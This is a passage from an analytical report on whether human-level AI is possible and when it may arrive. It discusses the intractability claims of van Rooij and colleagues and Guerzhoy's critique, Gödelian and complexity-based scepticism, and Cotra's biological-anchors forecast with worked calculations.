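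Shulman and Bostrom also cite as evidence that fairly sophisticated cognitive skills evolved several times, in lineages such as those of crows and octopuses that had only the earliest nervous systems in common. This suggests that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems existed, and the stage after that point is the part of evolution most relevant to engineers. The inference could fail if an early type of nervous system usually leads to a dead end and also crowds out better types. Earth would then be one of the few planets that happened to start with a good type.

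Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it. But the argument also assumes that what was not too hard for evolution is not too hard for engineers, and that needs separate evidence. They estimated that rerunning evolution on computers within a year would take at least 10³¹ operations per second, far beyond the 10¹⁶ that the best machine of their time managed. Shortcuts might reduce the requirement, but they could not say whether by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

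The brain is still an existence proof, however lucky evolution was to produce it. Any such luck affects only how long people might take to find something equivalent.

### The Sun and the power plant

Nuclear fusion shows that an existence proof may be little help in predicting when a technology will arrive. Fusion powers the Sun, and in the late 1930s Hans Bethe worked out the main reactions that power stars. In 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device, which showed that people could release fusion energy too. They still had to build a machine that controls fusion and produces more electricity than it uses.

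| Forecast | Date expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, president of the 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy | Controlled release of fusion energy within two decades | No power-producing reactor by 1975 |
| US Congress, in a 1980 law on fusion research | A demonstration plant around 2000 | Nobody built it |
| ITER, an international experimental reactor agreed in 2006 | First operation around 2016 | In 2024 its managers planned to start research in 2034 and use full fusion fuel in 2039 |

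In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion plant yet supplies a grid with electricity.

Fusion researchers can fairly answer that some of these dates assumed programmes that governments never funded. The 1980 goal, for example, was as much a plan as a prediction, and Congress did not fund it. Forecasters therefore have to predict budgets as well as understand the physics.

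The Sun is also a poor model for a power plant. Its own gravity holds the hot fuel together. Its core produces only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and it gives off so much energy because it is enormous. An engineer on Earth needs a different way to confine the fuel and far more power from each cubic metre. The brain is a better precedent in this respect because it is already small, uses little power, and works at body temperature.

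On the other hand, physicists understand the Sun far better than anyone understands the brain. If a detailed theory of the Sun did not enable people to predict when a fusion power plant would be built, the brain can hardly enable them to predict when human-level AI will arrive. But engineers may not need a detailed theory of the brain to build human-level AI. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, and AI companies now train systems they only partly understand.

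### One argument, many dates

People who accept the argument from brains and computation have disagreed about dates by a century or more. Deutsch is the clearest example of someone who is confident that human-level AI is possible but doesn't claim to know when it will arrive. In a 2012 essay, he wrote that AGI "must be possible" because of the universality of computation, but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. The summary of Deutsch and Siskin's later talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, lists the view that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with "no sign of its being imminent".

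Deutsch's two main claims are consistent, because the universality of computation has no bearing on how soon people will think of the right program. His argument does not justify the word "inevitable", because universality cannot guarantee what people will do.

Deutsch's "no sign" is compatible with AGI being close. He writes that the breakthrough might require only one more idea, though it would have to be one of the best ever. He reasons that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information needed for it must lie in the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. But that difference depends on everything a chimpanzee's brain already does, and programmers have to supply that as well. If he is right that one idea is missing, someone could have it soon or not for centuries.

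| Who | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | In about fifty years a program would play his imitation game well | Not achieved by 2000 |
| I. J. Good, 1965, as Chalmers reports | A machine beyond human intelligence by 2000 | Not achieved |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005, as Chalmers reports | Human-level AI by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Surprised if before 2040, but more likely than not by 2100 | Not yet due |
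| Deutsch, 2012 and later | No date | Cannot be scored |

Hawking and his co-authors also gave no date, but they compared the world's response to AI with ignoring a message from aliens who will arrive "in a few decades". That timescale does not follow from the physics, though readers could easily take it as a forecast that does.

Turing's forecast is the most instructive because he showed some of his working. He thought a computer would need about 10⁹ bits of storage, or 125 megabytes, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer had more disk space than that. He also thought the main problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years could write a billion digits. The calculation is correct, but it assumes the sixty already know what to write, and in 2000 nobody did.

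Turing told readers that they must accept as fact that digital computers can be built and can mimic a human clerk who follows rules, but he labelled his forecast a belief. He wrote that conjectures do no harm, provided it is clear "which are proved facts and which are conjectures". He said the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would be to wait until the end of the century and try the experiment.

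### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published what is probably the most famous argument against thinking machines. He imagined a man who speaks English but no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes back symbols that form good answers. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols by rules, does not understand anything merely because it runs the right program.

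Searle's argument grants that the program's answers are good. If he is right, a program could match a lawyer or a mathematician at every task and still lack understanding. Aaronson reports that if Searle's best friend turned out to have a microchip in place of a brain, Searle would conclude that the friend had never been a person. No test of performance could settle whether such a machine understands, but human-level AI, as most forecasters define it, doesn't depend on the answer. Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, and notes that machines that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

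Critics also question the thought experiment itself. If the rulebook were a giant lookup table, it would not fit in the universe. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that a man with ordinary mental powers could not search it quickly enough to fool anyone. If the program is compact enough to run, it must contain something like concepts and an ability to learn and reason, which makes it much less obvious that nothing in the room understands. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but takes no position on it.

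Another of Searle's objections bears more directly on the premise about computation. He noted that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and suggested that the computer is only the latest metaphor. Deutsch answers that universality is not a metaphor because it follows from the laws of physics. That is a good reason to think a computer could simulate a brain, but it does not show that a brain is a computer, or that a simulation has everything the original has. A simulated storm, for example, does not make anything wet. But a simulation that performs the tasks in the definition of human-level AI really does perform them, just as a proof found by a simulated mathematician is a real proof.

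### What existing machines add

If a machine does something, that proves machines can do it, without any argument from physics. It also proves that machines can do it at a cost people can afford. By 2026, engineers had built machines with many abilities that people once said were beyond them.

Turing forecast that by about 2000 an average judge in the Turing test would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, which met Turing's standard about 25 years late. But the forecast required only that a machine deceive judges for five minutes, a much smaller achievement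 than matching people at most cognitive tasks.

Mathematics is better evidence because a persuasive style cannot make a wrong proof correct. In 2011 Aaronson considered where people might have an advantage that no efficient program could match. He suggested search problems with a higher-level structure, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem or designing faster computer algorithms. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. An AI model discovered the faster quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 for problems related to the new encryption standards. These results do not refute every version of the idea that Aaronson considered, but they make it hard to believe that machines cannot design algorithms.

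Demonstrating separate abilities is not the same as demonstrating human-level AI. A system may solve Olympiad problems but fail at something any office worker does, such as remembering next month what a colleague explained today. People still disagree about whether any machine combines the abilities of one person.

Some researchers say human-level AI already exists. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already general intelligence, though flawed. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a similar case in *Nature*, arguing that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either.

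Dan Hendrycks and colleagues apply a stricter standard. In October 2025 they defined AGI as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divided this into ten abilities. GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, scored 57 per cent overall and almost zero on storing new long-term memories. Engineers can at least use the list to see what they would have to improve.

Deutsch rejects the comparison altogether. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview from before the current generation of chatbots, he says that AI and AGI are "almost the opposite of one another", because AI must do what its programmers want while creative people are fundamentally disobedient. He considers the decisive ability to be creating new explanations, and the example he has accepted is far more demanding than discovering an algorithm. In a public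 exchange with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in Berlin in September 2025, Deutsch agreed that it would be enough for a future model to solve quantum gravity and tell the story of how and why it did so. No physicist has solved quantum gravity yet, so a machine could match people at most cognitive tasks and still not meet this condition.

Under Chen and colleagues' standard, human-level AI already exists, which shows that it is possible and that any forecast putting its arrival in the future is mistaken. Under Hendrycks's or Deutsch's standard, the case that it is possible still depends partly on the brain, and so on the claim that engineers can find and afford a program that does what the brain does.

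## The claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

The argument from the brain leaves open whether anyone could find a program that does what a brain does. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest and four colleagues claim to prove that nobody can find one in a realistic amount of time by training a machine on human behaviour. They grant, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a suitable program exists. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, to illustrate that something possible can still be infeasible.

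### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with *n*, the length of the input. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in at most about *n*ᶜ steps, where *c* is a fixed number. It is intractable if no such method exists, for instance because even the fastest method needs twice as many steps each time the input grows by one symbol.

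On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a method that takes *n*³ steps finishes in less than a thousandth of a second at *n* = 60, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 37 years. At *n* = 100, the first takes a thousandth of a second and the second about 40 trillion years. A faster computer hardly helps the second method, because a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more symbols in the same time.

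Mathematicians can rarely prove outright that a problem is intractable, so they show instead that it is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody has solved quickly. Nearly all specialists believe that no such method exists, but this is still a conjecture (P ≠ NP). The proof by van Rooij and colleagues relies on a slightly stronger conjecture, because the learning methods it covers may use random samples.

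### The learning problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution, *D*, which determines how often each combination of a situation and a behaviour comes up. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the length of a situation. In each situation *s*, some set of behaviours *B*ₛ, out of all possible behaviours *B*, counts as human-like. Dr Ingenia also has a limit, *K*, on the length of the program she can store. She has to find a program *A* within that limit for which

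Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², Dr Ingenia's program has to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. Her method doesn't need to find such a program on every attempt, but its chance of finding one must also be non-negligible.

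Van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier than a real engineer's in other ways. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet. A good enough program is also guaranteed to exist. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in the real world.

### The reduction

The claimed proof of intractability connects the task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies random samples, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a one-bit answer. The samples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some efficient program of length at most *k* gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the second case, the best success rate is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With δ = 1/2 and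 *n* = 10,000, the advantage over a coin toss is less than one in 10³⁰.

These two cases could hardly be further apart, so it seems that telling them apart should be easy. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

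1. Treat each string in the puzzle as a situation and its answer as the behaviour, set *K* equal to *k*, and run the learning method on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.

This works because in the first case there is something to learn, so the method will eventually find a program that beats chance, while in the second case no such program exists. If the method succeeds in only one attempt out of a hundred, 500 attempts reduce the chance of missing to less than 1 per cent. The whole procedure takes only polynomial time, so a fast learning method would give a fast solution to a puzzle that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method can exist, and call this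 the Ingenia Theorem.

### What the theorem would rule out

The theorem rules out a single fast method that can learn from *every* source of samples that a short, efficient program could imitate. It does not specify how large a problem must be before learning becomes impractical. It also covers only learners whose information about people comes from samples of behaviour, so it does not apply to an engineer who copies a brain's wiring from a scan.

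Van Rooij and colleagues draw much larger conclusions. They write that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys". They extend the first claim to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that if engineers could quickly build and join the parts, there would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

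They also use the theorem against people who say that human-level AI is inevitable. Their criticism is sound even without it, because nobody has shown a method that is bound to succeed.

### One letter, two distributions

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, published the most detailed critique, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He found that van Rooij and colleagues use *D* in two different ways. They introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the samples in Hirahara's puzzle. It could not then be used to solve the puzzle, and the contradiction would disappear.

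Human behaviour has structure that a learning method can take advantage of. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and the pictures people look at contain edges, surfaces and objects. Guerzhoy compares this to the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. That problem is NP-complete, one of the standard hard problems, but it becomes easy if no condition involves more than two variables. The difficulty of the general problem therefore doesn't show that a particular list is hard.

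To show that the proof was flawed, he replaced "human behaviour" in it with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that nobody can train a computer to classify those photographs, which researchers have been doing successfully since 2012. The proof would apply equally to sorting images into bright and dark ones by their average brightness, which is trivial. It makes no use of open-endedness, and its reduction has only two possible behaviours, so it would not help to answer that human perception is open-ended and ImageNet is not.

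Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour precisely and then proving that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers a possible way to do this. Some functions used in cryptography produce outputs that are practically impossible to learn from examples, yet a person can compute them with pen and paper, so perhaps human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. But the task may become easy if the data include the person's intermediate steps or a textbook description of the function. If the data leave out all such information, the problem is hard only because they lack it.

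Anyone repairing the proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed to look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. There may be no bias that suits human behaviour as well, but nobody has proved this. Guerzhoy notes that he has not proved that such a bias exists either.

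### The authors' defence

Van Rooij has defended the proof by stressing that *D* is not completely arbitrary, because some fast program must be able to generate it. If thinking is efficient computation, human behaviour meets that condition. Guerzhoy answers that countless distributions no human would ever produce, including strings of gibberish, also meet it, and that the hard cases may all be among those. I don't see how the restriction answers this objection, because human behaviour can belong to a class that contains hard members without being hard itself.

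The Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on one of her talks, gives a more careful version of the result, which holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The paper's abstract omits this qualification. Learning might therefore be feasible with suitable assumptions, and choosing them is much of what machine-learning engineers do. Even so, van Rooij and several of her co-authors have continued to cite the theorem as proof that scaling up AI to human-level cognition is intractable.

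Van Rooij and colleagues also respond to people who point to successful AI systems. They say that such systems seem human-like only when they aren't tested critically enough. Many systems have failed stricter tests. But Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than chance, and they write that existing systems fail to meet even that standard. However, when a language model guesses the next word of an unfamiliar article from tens of thousands of possible words, it is right far more often than it would be by chance.

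They could reply that the theorem concerns ever longer and more complex situations, so success at any particular length does not contradict it. But if no result at a finite size can count against the theorem, the theorem cannot support their practical conclusion about the systems engineers will build in the next few decades.

Hardness results still carry some information. One participant in an online discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* agrees that they pose no obstacle to general intelligence, but objects to dismissing them as evidence, because problems that are hard in the worst case are often hard in practice. The theorem is a good reason not to expect one method to learn everything, but it does not show that machines cannot learn human behaviour.

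In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy raises a problem for anyone who believes that no physical process could tractably produce human-level language. Physical processes on Earth did produce it, so a person with this belief must accept either that the hard problems are easy (P = NP) or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, which Shulman and Bostrom's observation selection effect would allow. The dilemma has less force against the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution never had to imitate samples of human behaviour.

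### Lucas and Penrose: no program could do it

Guerzhoy's later paper sorts sceptical arguments by what they deny. Some people deny that any program could do what people do, and others that anyone could run such a program, or learn it from the available data. The strongest of these denials is the first, and its best-known defenders are Lucas and Penrose. Their argument from Gödel's theorem goes roughly like this:

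1. Suppose that a machine follows a consistent set of rules, *F*, and can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can establish.
2. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement, *G*, that in effect asserts that *F* cannot prove *G*. If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.
3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true.
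4. She can therefore establish a truth that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave to an early version of the argument in 1960, is that the third step fails. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and a machine that follows *F* can prove that as well. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to capture all of her mathematical reasoning, so it would be enormously complicated, and she has no evident way to check it for contradictions. Able mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

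If Lucas and Penrose were right, no computer program, however large, could match a mathematician. Chalmers pointed out that even then, another kind of machine might.

### Landgrebe and Smith: no model of the mind

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also use the word "impossible". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the case from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being. They are materialists and do not appeal to a soul or to exotic physics.

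The technical part of their argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one long history has the same average as many histories taken together, so past observations are a good guide to the future. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 is 1.05. But a typical player has about as many losses as wins, so her money shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, then after a hundred rounds the average holding is about $13,000 and a typical player has about 50 cents.

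Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic too, so the situations in which people use an AI system will always differ from the data on which it learned. If so, good results in training do not guarantee good performance later. That is true, but the lack of a guarantee does not make good performance impossible. Non-ergodicity by itself does not prevent modelling either, since the gamble is non-ergodic and anyone can calculate exactly how it behaves. They acknowledge this, and say that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on their claim about complex systems and not on the mathematics of ergodicity.

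The paper gives three answers to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. First, the principle is an unproven conjecture. Second, simulating a brain would require the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. Third, even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and could not predict an open environment. The first two answers are correct, but they count only against copying a particular brain particle by particle. As for the third, people can't predict an open environment either, so a simulated lawyer would not have to foresee the world any better than a real lawyer does.

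Landgrebe and Smith write that simulation could be possible in principle. Their view is that the necessary models can't be obtained in practice. In this report's terms, that is a claim about feasibility, extended to all future time.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist who worked at the same university as Smith, applied this distinction to their book in his review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). An "epistemic cannot" means that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, and a "logical cannot" means that no mathematics ever could. Rapaport argues that the book asserts a logical cannot but supports only an epistemic one. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such derivation. They support their claim that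 no revolution in mathematics will make such models possible by citing the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

Demanding a logical proof that human-level AI is impossible may be too strict. People reasonably call perpetual motion machines impossible because well-tested laws of physics rule them out, and Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to such machines. But no comparable law rules out human-level AI.

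Rapaport's other objection seems to me the more damaging one.

He argues that human-level AI doesn't need a perfect model. People drive cars and hold conversations with only a partial understanding of the world, and they sometimes miss puns. A machine that did about as well would be good enough. He compares the book's reasoning to an argument that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

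Landgrebe and Smith also examine AI benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined from a popular programming test. The audit also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions during training. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a flawed test does not show that models lack an ability, and that models still make measurable progress on tests designed to avoid such leaks. However, they predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. The quantum algorithm that an AI model discovered in 2026 counts against that prediction, since nobody had published the method before.

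### Dettmers: too expensive to build

In December 2025 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large AI models run on modest hardware, published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He wanted the debate to consider "the physical reality of computation". A chip has to move numbers from memory to where it calculates with them, which takes time and energy. Dettmers argues that AI chips have improved little in value for money since around 2018, apart from one-time gains such as calculating with fewer digits. Meanwhile, each equal step of improvement in AI takes a multiple of the resources the previous step took. If every step needs ten times as much computing, three steps need a thousand times as much, and without cheaper chips the money soon runs out. He expected only another year or two of useful scaling.

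The computer scientist Dan Fu replied that same month, arguing that AI developers were far from the limits of their existing hardware. Training runs used only a fraction of their chips' computing capacity, and the models then available had been trained on older chips than the ones companies were installing. Both men were arguing about how much improvement remained at an acceptable price, an engineering question that measurements over the following years can answer.

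In his essay, Dettmers forecasts the future of one family of chips and the budgets of the companies that buy them. Despite its title, the essay contains no argument that human-level AI is impossible. The physics of moving information cannot rule out human-level intelligence, because the brain also has to move information through space and does so on very little power. If Dettmers is right, human-level AI may arrive late or never, but it would still be possible.

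### LeCun: not with language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, makes the narrower claim that language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a world model. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. Guerzhoy interprets this as a claim about learning. Large enough neural networks can represent almost any such model, so the dispute is over whether they can learn one from text.

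LeCun has also given a simple calculation in his talks. If a model has a probability *e* of going irretrievably wrong with each word, then an answer of *n* words is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model gets one word in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-word answer will be free of errors 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-word answer about once in 22,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from them. A system that checks its work and corrects its mistakes can break the second assumption, much as error correction lets a quantum computer perform more operations than its raw error rate would allow. Researchers have to measure how reliably language models can do this.

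LeCun believes machines can reach human-level intelligence. In 2022 he published the proposal *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and he later left Meta to found a company that builds world models. If he is right about language models, forecasters who extrapolate from their progress to human-level AI are using the wrong trend, and its arrival date depends on how soon a different method works.

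## The biological anchors report: a date from estimates of computing power

Unlike LeCun, who thinks language models are the wrong method, some forecasters expect roughly the present methods to produce human-level AI. They need to know how much computing power that would take and when somebody will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed answer in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system.

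TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra associates it with a rise in world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent. TAI could come well after human-level AI, because factories, laws and habits would take time to change.

### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing speed from a 2020 report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, which gave a range of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵. Neuroscientists can count synapses, but nobody knows how many operations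 it takes to match one signal, because that depends on which details of a neuron matter for thinking.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a second. To estimate how much more, Cotra considered several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The simplest is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra thought this was much too low, partly because machines learn from far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3 had already trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She therefore multiplied the figure by a thousand, a number she says she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

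The estimate at the other extreme is based on evolution. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10⁴ operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, they would have performed 10⁴¹ operations. She believed that engineers could improve on evolution, but did not lower the figure, as "an easy fudge" to offset things she might have omitted.

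The three anchors with the most weight between them combine the brain's speed with the observed behaviour of artificial neural networks:

training operations = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much material as a person does in one second. *H* is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon may be a single word for predicting the next word and months for managing a project. The last term is the number of horizons the model must learn from. It grows with *P*, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and Cotra put α at about 0.8.

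Cotra set *F* at 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times the brain's speed, because she judged the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. Networks that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and her central estimates imply that they would need roughly 10¹⁴ horizons of data. If one horizon lasts 3 × 10⁴ seconds, or about eight hours, training takes 10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ operations. If it lasts about a year, training takes a thousand times more. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

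The table gives her weights, with medians from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's work from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
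| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | The work of all animal nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution needed | – | 10% |

Cotra adjusted the anchors using evidence from existing AI. DeepMind had used about 10²³ operations, at a cost of about $1 million, to train AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II. She reasoned that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷.

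She also tested the genome anchor against what AI could do in 2020. She calculated that if the anchor were right, a few million dollars would have been enough to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build such models without success, so she gave the anchor a weight of only 10 per cent.

### From a requirement to a date

These requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation, so forecasters often speak of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as the computation used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If an improvement halves the computation needed, the effective compute of the same training run doubles.

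According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years. She expected the price to stop falling after a millionfold drop, and spending to stop growing once it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output.

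The model gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the work, that the estimates were "very much in flux". In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that in 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at roughly 15 per cent. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

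### Ten months or two and a half years

The growth rates determine how much a mistake about the brain matters. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient:

- Effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3, or 15, each year.
- The logarithm of 15 to base 10 is 1.18, so a tenfold increase takes 1 ÷ 1.18 years, or about ten months.

If the true requirement is ten times higher than a forecaster thinks, her date moves by only ten months. With Cotra's slower rates, and two and a half years for algorithms to double in efficiency, the same mistake costs more:

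- Cheaper computation contributes a factor of 1.32 a year, spending 1.41 and algorithms 1.32.
- Together they make 2.46, whose logarithm is 0.39, so a tenfold increase takes about two years and seven months.

If the largest training run of 2025 was worth 10²⁷ operations at 2020 efficiency, and the requirement is the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴, a large enough run becomes affordable in 2031 at the fast rates and in 2044 at the slow rates, even though the biological assumptions are the same.

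Fast growth makes the date depend less on the brain estimate and more on when the growth stops. Even the gap of thirteen powers of ten between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take eleven years to cross at the fast rates, compared with 33 at the slow ones. But fivefold growth for eleven years would multiply training compute by almost 50 million, and nobody could pay for that without far cheaper chips.

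The fast rates are close to recent measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computation needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows about three- to fourfold a year. Estimates vary with what researchers count. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year by comparing the most efficient models to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025, including improvements made after the main training. Catching up may be easier than reaching a new level of ability, since later developers know that the level can be reached and can learn from the earlier model.

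### What Cotra measured and what she judged

| Input | What measurement supplied | What judgment supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the brain | Numbers of synapses and their firing rates | Operations per signal |
| Size of the model | Operations per parameter in networks of 2020 | That it needs ten times the brain's operations |
| Training data | How data needs grew in far smaller networks | That the pattern continues, and the horizon |
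| Genome anchor | 750 megabytes of genetic information | That genes are comparable to parameters |
| Price of computation | Past prices | When the fall will stop |
| Algorithms | Mainly one study of image recognition | A slower rate than the study found |
| Spending | Costs of past megaprojects | Doubling time and ceiling |
| Weights of the anchors | Indirect evidence, such as the video-game test | Almost everything |

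Most of the measurements are sound, but the calculation multiplies them by judgments, so the result can be no more reliable than the weakest judgment that affects it much. Solar forecasters could check their error bars against thousands of past cases, but nobody has a set of earlier brains and AI systems for checking the horizon or the weights.

### Yudkowsky's objection

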